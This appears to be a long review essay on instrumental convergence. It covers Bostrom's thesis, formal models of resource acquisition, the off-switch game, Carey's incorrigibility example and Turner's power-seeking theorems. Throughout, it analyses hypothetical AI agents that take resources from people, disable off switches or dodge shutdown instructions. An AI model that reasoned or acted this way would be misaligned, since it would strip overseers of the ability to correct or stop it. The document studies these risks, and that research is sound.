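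Greater intelligence could let an agent shape the whole future if its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Bostrom says that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would place a very high value on improving its mind.

Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values, but the agent has to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Bostrom gives the example of handloom weavers, who opposed the more efficient mechanical looms with good reason, since they expected the machines to make their skills obsolete. He concludes that we have to judge a technology in its social setting and by a particular agent's final values. This is sensible, but it makes the claim less informative. If "better technology" means technology whose benefits to the agent outweigh its drawbacks,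 every agent will want it, and we still won't know what any of them will build.

Bostrom also lists reasons why even an all-powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped. The agent might have no use for the technology, find it too expensive, value not developing it, or have promised not to. It might also fear for its own stability, so a world government, for example, might avoid inventing anything that would help rebels.

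Bostrom thinks a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run on, even if it had no interest in the status that people often seek through wealth. Mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so the machine could use them to run faster or for longer, make backups, or build defences. Expansion would also take few of its existing resources, because it would only have to launch one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for the planet and to protect it.

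Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose launching another probe in the distant future would use 1 unit of resources and bring in 2 soon afterwards. A machine that values everything at that date at a tenth of its present value would count these as 0.1 and 0.2, so the launch would still be worthwhile. Developing the first probe is different because it uses resources long before any return, and Bostrom accepts that a high discount rate could discourage that investment.

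### Thirty-two paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom argues that even a goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited resource acquisition. Once an expected utility maximiser has made the paperclips, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly and that each one meets the specification.

Suppose the machine is 0.99 sure that it has succeeded, and each round of tests, with any necessary repairs, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first three rounds raise its chance of success to 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999. The gains are 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009, and later gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If testing has no drawbacks, the machine always has a reason to continue, and to gather more resources whenever the tests require them. If each round also lowers its chance of success by 0.001, the machine stops after the first round.

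Omohundro had expected machines with built-in limits on their goals to be under pressure to exceed those limits. Bostrom's footnote suggests that this pressure could come from the machine's remaining uncertainty about whether it has succeeded. The pressure arises only if the machine tries to make success as probable as possible, because a machine that only had to be 99 per cent sure could stop once it reached that level.

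Bostrom states two further conditions: acquiring the resources must have no relevant cost to the agent, and no other action may have higher expected utility. For a machine that cares only about its 32 paperclips, a large electricity bill is not a relevant cost, but a chance that its neighbours will object to the testing and melt down the paperclips is. If seizing a factory for the next round of tests carries a 0.001 risk of this, and the round would add only 0.0009 to the chance of success, the machine should not seize the factory. The example therefore depends on how other agents would respond, although it doesn't mention any.

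### An agent without rivals

A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is an agent that faces no significant rival or opposition. The machine that spreads through the universe with von Neumann probes is a superintelligent singleton. He thinks an extremely wide range of final goals would give such an agent reason to acquire unlimited resources.

Bostrom doesn't claim the same for other agents. Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or for one competing with others of similar power. A latecomer may find that its rivals have already claimed everything within reach. If a superintelligence is unsure whether powerful rivals exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and Bostrom says these considerations may be important qualifications to his examples. He adds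 that a superintelligence might suspect that it is in another superintelligence's simulation, and its instrumental reasons would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

In Shulman's terms, a singleton's chance of success is close to 1, so it does better by taking what it wants than by accepting almost any deal. This assumption may also explain why Bostrom leaves money and a good reputation off his list. Both help people with nearly every goal they have, in nearly every society, but a singleton would have nobody to pay or impress.

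The condition limits what the argument can show about takeover. A machine that hasn't yet taken control isn't a singleton, because people can still oppose it. How a singleton would use the universe is evidence about the value of victory, V in Shulman's inequality, but not about the chance of winning or the value of cooperating in the meantime. Bostrom's special case of an agent about to become the first superintelligence is closer to the period before takeover, but it assumes that the agent is already in a position to gain a decisive advantage.

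In 2012, Bostrom cautiously concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would leave human interests alone. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Even humans who pose no threat are made of matter it could use. He grants that people might arrange a situation in which such a machine does best by promoting their welfare, but it would behave well only while that situation lasted.

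### The wording of 2014

Bostrom repeated the thesis in chapter 7 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He kept the first half of the 2012 wording but changed "many intelligent agents" at the end to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", as quoted in Danaher's post for the IEET. "Situated" is a reminder that agents act in particular circumstances. "A broad spectrum" suggests more variety than "many", but neither phrase specifies a proportion of agents.

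The conclusion Bostrom drew from convergence grew stronger. In the abstract of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's 2014 claim that convergence gives reason to regard existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. A default outcome is what happens unless something prevents it, so showing that catastrophe is the default requires much more than showing that it can't be ruled out.

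Readers could easily state the thesis even more strongly. Danaher explains it with the basic rule that anything likely to help an agent across a wide range of environments, whatever its final goals, is likely to be a sub-goal "of all agents". Bostrom had written "many" and then "a broad spectrum", and his exceptions rule out "all". Danaher describes many of those exceptions himself, so he probably meant the rule as shorthand.

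### How wide is a wide range?

A shop can stock a wide range of shoes without having most of the shoes ever made. Similarly, a means can be useful for an endless variety of goals that make up only a small share of the goals that AI systems will have. To find out how likely an agent is to pursue a means, one has to weight each combination of goal and situation by its probability:

P(pursuit) = Σ P(g, s) × D(g, s).

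Here P(g, s) is the probability that the agent has goal g in situation s, and D(g, s) is 1 if such an agent would pursue the means and 0 if it would not. The sum is over all combinations of goal and situation.

Suppose two forecasters agree that an agent will seek unlimited resources if and only if it has an open-ended goal and no strong rivals. The first thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a future system will have an open-ended goal and a 0.8 chance that it will have no strong rivals. If these are independent, the probability that it will seek unlimited resources is 0.72. The second puts the two chances at 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.03. Both can accept that the resources would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations, since there are countless possible open-ended goals and countless possible situations without strong rivals. Only the first forecaster can accept that the system is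 likely to pursue them. Bostrom writes that usefulness across a wide range implies likely pursuit, but that inference depends on probabilities he doesn't give.

Counting possible goals can't show how wide a range is, because there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues later used probability distributions over goals, and Gallow asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. An intermediate proposal restricts the claim to simple goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if the best policies for "most compactly describable goals" are likely to fall within it. "Most" is stronger than "a wide range", and a best policy takes a strategy's drawbacks into account. But the length of a goal's description depends on the language used, and a real system's goals might have no short description.

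Exceptions are hard to weigh for the same reason. The LessWrong Wiki mentions a system that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible, and calls such cases rare. Such goals seem strange, but a designer worried about runaway machines might give many systems the goal of using few resources.

### The case for leaving it loose

Bostrom had good reason not to give a number in 2012. Nobody knew which goals future developers would build into their systems, and any distribution he chose would have looked more precise than his evidence allowed. He also didn't need a number to justify his warning. Engineers close a bridge well before they think it is likely to collapse, and even a 0.03 chance that a superintelligence will try to take everything would be reason enough for caution. This argument supports his claim that people cannot blithely assume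 they are safe, but not the claim that catastrophe is the default.

People also make good predictions from loose generalisations. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Someone opening a petrol station doesn't need a probability distribution over those destinations. Danaher compares convergent means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick" in evolution, such as eyesight, which is useful in so many environments that very different lineages have evolved it.

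But the owner of the petrol station can watch the traffic, and biologists can examine the animals and find exceptions, such as cave fish that lost their eyes after generations in the dark. In 2012 nobody had seen a superintelligence, so Bostrom had to infer what such agents would do from their reasons alone.

The best defence is that the weights sometimes make no difference. If a means is worth pursuing for every goal and in every situation that anyone takes seriously, P(pursuit) is 1 whatever probabilities one assigns. Bostrom's singleton comes close to this. When expansion takes almost no effort and nobody can oppose it, even a slight benefit is enough reason to expand, and it is hard to think of many goals that would not benefit from more matter and energy. The weights start to matter when the machine has rivals or when people can still switch it off. A deal then serves some goals better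 and a fight serves others, so one needs to know how probable each goal is.

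## The first formal models, 2015 to 2017: resources without opposition and certainty about goals

Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent that can expand almost effortlessly and unopposed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of such an agent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They admitted that their theorems would seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's arguments obvious, but not everyone did. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. A model could show what would have to be true for him to be right.

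### A universe divided into regions

The model universe has a fixed number of regions, each in some state. At each time step the agent picks an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent has a stock of resources to divide among the regions. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as matter and energy. For example, the agent might be unable to affect a distant region until it has the resources that represent space travel.

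The agent wants the universe to end up in the best possible state, and the utility of a final state is the sum of the utilities of its regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and U₁(s₁) is how much the agent values that state. If U₁ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to region 1 and will act there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

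Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it never uses up resources and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. The formal definition is stricter than the example, because every step has to return all the resources the agent puts into it, so a panel that takes a year to generate that much energy would not qualify.

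They prove three theorems. Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the agent could gain resources there using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. The first theorem is that at least one optimal plan then takes resources from the region, since doing so doesn't harm the agent's goals. This result is weak because another optimal plan may leave the region alone. The second theorem adds the assumption that the resources would let the agent achieve something better elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region.

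The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Suppose the best outcome it can achieve elsewhere is worth 100 without the region's resources and 107 with them. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 5 to the agent, every optimal plan takes resources, because the agent gains 7 elsewhere and cannot lose more than 5 in the region. If the difference is worth 10, the theorem doesn't apply, though the agent might still take the resources if that made the region only slightly worse.

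"Taking resources" here means performing at least one action that gives the agent something new. The agent need not take everything in the region, and trading with the inhabitants would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only while trade brings in more than force would, much the same comparison that Shulman made in 2010.

### The bit universe

Their example of an agent that does empty a region is set in a universe made of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others.

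Suppose region A, where people live, has a weight of 1 and region B has a weight of 3. The agent loses 1 by burning a 1 in A and gains 3 by using the energy to turn a 0 in B into a 1, for a net gain of 2. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) adds up utility over time instead of counting only the final state, so the exchange gains 2 per time step. If the weights were reversed, the same exchange would lose 2, and the agent would instead burn 1s in B to turn 0s in A into 1s.

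In a slightly larger case, each region has four bits and the agent starts with no energy. Region A begins as 1 1 0 0 and region B as 0 0 0 0.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Best final state of A | Best final state of B | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | one 1, three Xs | 13 |

The agent destroys A when A has the lower weight and fills it with 1s when A has the higher weight. If the inhabitants valued the pattern 1 1 0 0, they would lose it either way.

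Which bits the agent burns depends on their values as well as the weights of their regions. A 0 left in place is worth nothing to the agent, so it may burn a 0 in a region it favours to spare a 1 in a region it cares about less. If region A had a weight of 0 and there were enough 0s elsewhere, the agent would burn all of A's bits, or all but one.

### What the model leaves out

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent always finds the best feasible plan. They acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that they cannot use the model to work out when a less capable system would begin stripping regions of resources. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death or its need for computers only crudely.

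Adding up the regions' utilities excludes goals about how regions compare, such as keeping two of them equally well off. Within a region, the theorems allow any utility function. The bit universe is more restrictive, because the tenth 1 in a region is worth the same as the first. If the first two 1s in A were worth 5 each, the agent would not burn them to gain 3 in B.

The model scores only the final state, and the agent can act for as long as it likes before halting, so delay carries no penalty. In reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy in space would not protect Earth, because the agent could take Earth's resources as well. To show that it would spare Earth, one would have to show that stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible given that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a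 day. This reply relies on the agent having time to exploit every region that yields a net gain. If it were in a hurry, it might put all its machinery where the returns are highest.

The model's largest omission is opposition to the agent. A region can contain people whose reactions the agent predicts, but the region's next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. People in one region therefore cannot respond to an attack by striking another region or seizing the agent's reserves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental", which is true in the model because nothing in it reacts to how much the agent owns. They suggest that later work study competition between similarly powerful agents.

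### Thorstad's objections and the possible replies

Thorstad finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He notes that he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The third theorem worries him more because it covers agents that do care about people. But nearly every agent sometimes moves resources from one place to another, and often it should. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that the agent is likely to find an option that takes enough resources to disempower humanity permanently, and that it would judge that option better than the alternatives. The theorems describe what an agent does if the gain is large enough, but not how often the gain will be that large.

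He also objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers. They could give a large weight to the region where people live, which he calls "a simple matter", and the agent would then bring resources into that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer this in the second row of the table. A large weight makes the agent care a lot about 1s in region A, but the inhabitants may care about something else. The difficult part is specifying what the weight should multiply. Thorstad replies that the theorems do nothing to show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to represent, or that a machine's preferences will be independent of them. He is right, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares take both claims from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But his remedy is not enough, because choosing a large weight doesn't settle which states of the region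 count as good.

He also complains that the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but has very simple preferences. Philosophers who study the distribution of resources have many ways to block objectionable trade-offs, including bounded utilities, risk aversion and absolute prohibitions, and he sees no reason why a superintelligent agent could not use them. The agent in the model also does not respond to moral reasons.

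Thorstad also proposes simpler safeguards. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose seizing region A is worth 1,000 with a γ of 0.1, and a harmless alternative is worth 50 with a γ of 1. Multiplying by γ gives 100 against 50, so the agent still seizes the region. Multiplying by γ² gives 10 against 50, so the agent chooses the alternative, but it would still seize a region worth 10,000, which would score 100. He also suggests having the agent ignore every act whose γ falls below a threshold. That would work however much the seizure was worth, provided the agent's estimates of γ were accurate.

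Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept most of this. They say their model doesn't show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous, and they recommend either building systems that don't maximise or choosing utility functions that give the right incentives towards people. Thorstad's safeguards are examples of both. The remaining disagreement, which the theorems cannot resolve, is about how hard such safeguards are to build. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the results, also pointed to the institute's work on "corrigibility", the design of agents that let people correct them or switch them off.

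### The off-switch game

The agent in the bit universe knows exactly what every bit is worth, whereas the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is unsure what its goal requires. Russell, a co-author, expressed the usual argument that a machine will resist shutdown in his line about fetching coffee.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular human. It is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to her. It can act at once, bypassing her control, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

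If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. A rational human who knows the true value will allow the action if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −8. Waiting for the human has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

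Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the switch worked at random, waiting could never be better than both other options.

If the robot is sure the action is worth +10, the benefit disappears because it has nothing to learn from the human. Any chance that she will switch it off by mistake then gives it a reason to stop her. The next table compares a human who always chooses correctly with one who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

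| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10, not −8 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human always right | Value of waiting, human wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the less reliable human, the robot should wait only if its confidence is below about 0.88. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not give her an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

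Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for the advantage of waiting, Δ, when the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and her choices depend strongly on how good the action is, and least reason when it has a strong opinion and she often overrules it.

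Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions available.

Uncertainty is also not enough to make a robot accept shutdown unless it has the right kind of goal. A robot that didn't know whether its final goal was to make paperclips or staples would learn nothing from a human reaching for the switch, unless her choice were evidence about which goal it had. In the game, the robot's final goal is to serve her, so her choice is always relevant. The argument that a machine will resist shutdown therefore needs the premise that either the machine is already sure enough what its goal requires, or the human's decision gives it too little useful information.

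The robot in the game can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that waiting does not reduce the plan's value. If waiting reduced that value by more than 4 in the first example, the robot would act at once.

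*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and an AI assistant knows which version a program for deleting files was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program written for 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running the one written for 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

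If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs the old version without asking and waits only with the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the human, even though it shares her goal and she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a similar agent will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, it knows everything the human observes and she never requests a needless shutdown.

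### Carey's reply: uncertainty about the wrong things

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the off-switch game among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown need not be difficult. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already argued that the game's reassurance depends on the robot's software being correct. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while working out what that reward is.

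Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ will change its choice.

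The error and the bad value of θ occur together in 5 per cent of cases. People lose 50 in each of these, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent are worth at most 2 each, adding no more than 1.9, so on average people are better off without the robot. Giving it the option of shutting down doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to use it.

Carey invented the chance of an error and the size of the loss, so the example is not evidence about how often such faults occur. If the bad outcome were worth −10 instead of −50, the robot could be worth running despite the risk, but the faulty version would still ignore the human. The example shows that a robot can be uncertain and still ignore the human if its uncertainty doesn't cover what has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left mistakes of this kind for future work.

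One remedy is to program the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to, regardless of its own calculations. She can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This arrangement is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which it never receives the shutdown instruction, it will take it, and the average becomes negative again.

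Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a robot with no fault will shut down, and nobody will get any use from it. A subtler scheme, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. In a simple version, the robot accepts the switch if avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, and avoids it if that would leave the robot slightly better off. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic as the first, because the robot might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power.

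He would prefer a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify completely, which would work even if the rest of the software had serious errors. He thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework. The robot would need to have no reason to remove or damage the module, and some small reason to keep it.

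## Turner and colleagues, 2019 to 2021: what the environment must be like

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that an intelligent machine would have no reason to want to take over the world. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Zador and LeCun thought people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our own primate history. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

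LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text. Russell answered with a small model in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best way for the robot to fetch the coffee is to press the button, although nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

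Zador questioned whether this was the best way. People might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and a robot too powerful for either to matter could put a force field around its off switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a solution but not one anybody would expect.

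Both were right about the environments they had in mind. As with Omohundro's chess robot and its off switch, pressing the button is worthwhile only if the risk it removes is greater than the risk of retaliation.

LeCun objected instead that the scenario needed people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He argued that people could change a goal that turned out badly, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this example supported his own side, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong goal in the first place. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing such problems but that Russell would not.

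Nobody in the thread said how often, across possible goals, seeking power would be the best choice in a given environment. A single toy model isn't enough to work that out, and neither is a list of environments where seeking power isn't the best choice.

### Two versions of a theorem

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, cited the exchange and tried to answer the question mathematically. He imagined drawing the reward for each state of an environment independently from the same distribution, then asked which actions would most often be optimal. One of his theorems compares how much each of two next states adds to the agent's power. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the first state adds a hundred times as much as the second, an optimal policy is at least fifty times as likely to go through the first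 state.

Turner concluded that optimal agents that care about the distant future would usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation, and he thought that the optimal policies of most such agents in the real world would be "malign". But he admitted that the theorems required every state to have the same distribution of rewards. Without that assumption, somebody could tailor a distribution to make any part of an environment look convergent.

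The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Turner wrote with several co-authors, removes the assumption. They allow any distribution, however tailored, and compare it with rearranged versions of itself. They also state their conclusion more carefully, saying that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, that agents in real tasks often lack full information, and that real training rarely produces optimal behaviour. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this version, as Thorstad noted in 2026.

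### States, policies and discounting

A Markov decision process models an agent's choices using states, actions, transitions between states and rewards. At each step, the agent is in one state and collects that state's reward. Its current state and its action determine where it can go next, regardless of how it reached its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

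"More reward" needs a way of comparing rewards at different times. The usual method is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes at the next step and about 0.35 if it comes in ten steps. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. If an agent stays forever in a state with reward r, its total discounted reward is r/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9 a permanent reward of 0.8 is worth 8.

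### Measuring power

Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it, he takes a state, works out the most reward an agent could earn from there for each possible reward function, and averages the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward from following an optimal policy starting at s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, POWER would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

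For a state with reward r that the agent can never leave, V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, r averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2, the lowest any state can have with those rewards. If the agent can move at once from a state to any of three permanent states, that state's POWER is 3/4, because the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4.

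Waiting reduces POWER. Turner compares a state where the agent can immediately choose between two permanent states with one where it must wait a step before choosing among three. The first state has a POWER of 2/3, and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. The two are equal when γ is 2/3. When γ is 0.5, the second state's POWER is 0.625, so having two options now is better. When γ is 0.9, it is 0.725, so waiting for three is better.

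Turner considered a simpler measure, the number of states an agent can reach, but that number would be the same whether the agent could stay in a good state or only pass through it.

### What "most" means

Turner and his co-authors illustrate their main results with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down. It can't come back from any of these. Each room has an entrance that leads to either of two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can then stay in either state or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in the top state.

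Every route in the left-hand room has a matching route in the right-hand room, but the agent can also stay at the top of the right-hand room. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the right-hand room's options contain a copy of the left-hand room's.

If going left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of each pair of matching states makes going right strictly better. After the swap, the agent can go right, follow the route that matches its old one, and earn what it used to earn on the left. On the left, it can now earn at most what it used to earn on the right, which was less. So every reward function that favours the left has a partner that favours the right. Some reward functions favour the right both before and after the swap. For example, if staying at the top right earns 0.8 per step and the only other reward is 1 at the top left, a far-sighted agent goes right,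 because on the left it would earn that 1 only every other step. If the two rewards are swapped, it still goes right, where it earns 1 at every step.

To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and leave out the cases in which the two options tie. If one option is better in at least half of the remaining rearrangements, they call it better for most reward functions. They treat uncertain rewards the same way, by rearranging a whole probability distribution.

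Their first main result is that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. The second is that if the routes opened by one action include a copy of those opened by another, the first action is optimal at least as often, again for most reward functions. This result also requires that no third action lead to the states in question, because swapping rewards could then make that action better or worse too. Both results hold at every discount rate.

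### Four permanent states

The shutdown case usually needs a further theorem. An agent that avoids shutdown may pass through several states before it settles, so its routes need not contain an exact copy of going straight to one state and staying there. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, and compare the places where the agent can settle.

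Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or walk down a corridor to a choice among three other permanent states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to these four states, one to each.

| Reward for shutdown | Best reward among the other three | Number of arrangements | Better choice for a far-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | avoid shutdown |
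| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 | avoid shutdown |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 6 | avoid shutdown |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 6 | accept shutdown |

Avoiding shutdown is better in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Any four different rewards would give the same count, because shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 3/4 per step from the best of the three other states and 1/2 from shutdown. With 99 alternatives instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be better in 99 per cent of arrangements. Turner applied similar reasoning to games and concluded that most reward functions would favour staying alive in Pac-Man and prolonging a game of noughts and crosses as long as possible.

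The example also clarifies Zador's point about retaliation. Suppose that resisting works only half the time and that failure leads to the same shutdown state. Resisting is still better in the same 18 arrangements, because the agent would have been shut down anyway. But suppose instead that its owner would have left it running nine times in ten, and that resisting provokes her, so that it stays running only half the time. In those 18 arrangements, the agent now does better not to resist. Whether resistance is convergent thus depends on what would have happened to the agent if it had done nothing.

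Turner and colleagues prove nothing comparable about taking resources from other agents. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Turner had left environments with several agents to later work.

The claim that optimal policies seek POWER is also not true by definition. In one of their environments, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, going north is optimal only a third of the time and going north-east two thirds. POWER is an average over many reward functions, whereas the agent has only one and can often reach high reward more directly, just as a traveller who knows she is going to the next town should take the bus rather than wait at a large airport with flights to many places.

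### What fails without each premise

The results assume that the environment is finite. With infinitely many states, there would be infinitely many rearrangements, and "at least half" of them would have no obvious meaning. The agent also has to know which state it is in and where each action leads, because having more options helps only if it can tell them apart. Suppose the three states at the end of the corridor lie behind identical doors. The agent can't choose the best one, so it can expect only the average of the three. If shutdown is worth 0.6, the others average about 0.47 and the agent should accept shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is now better in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and with independent uniform rewards both choices are worth 1/2 on average.

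Symmetry matters because a larger set of options is not always better. Suppose the agent can identify the three states but must keep moving among them. It again gets only their average, and the count is again 12 of 24. The three states no longer include an option like staying in one place, so they don't contain the copy of the shutdown option that the theorem requires. Without a copy, which option is more likely to be optimal can also depend on how rewards are distributed. In one of Turner's early examples, two routes are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are more common than low ones, one of the routes has up to a 0.54 chance of being optimal.

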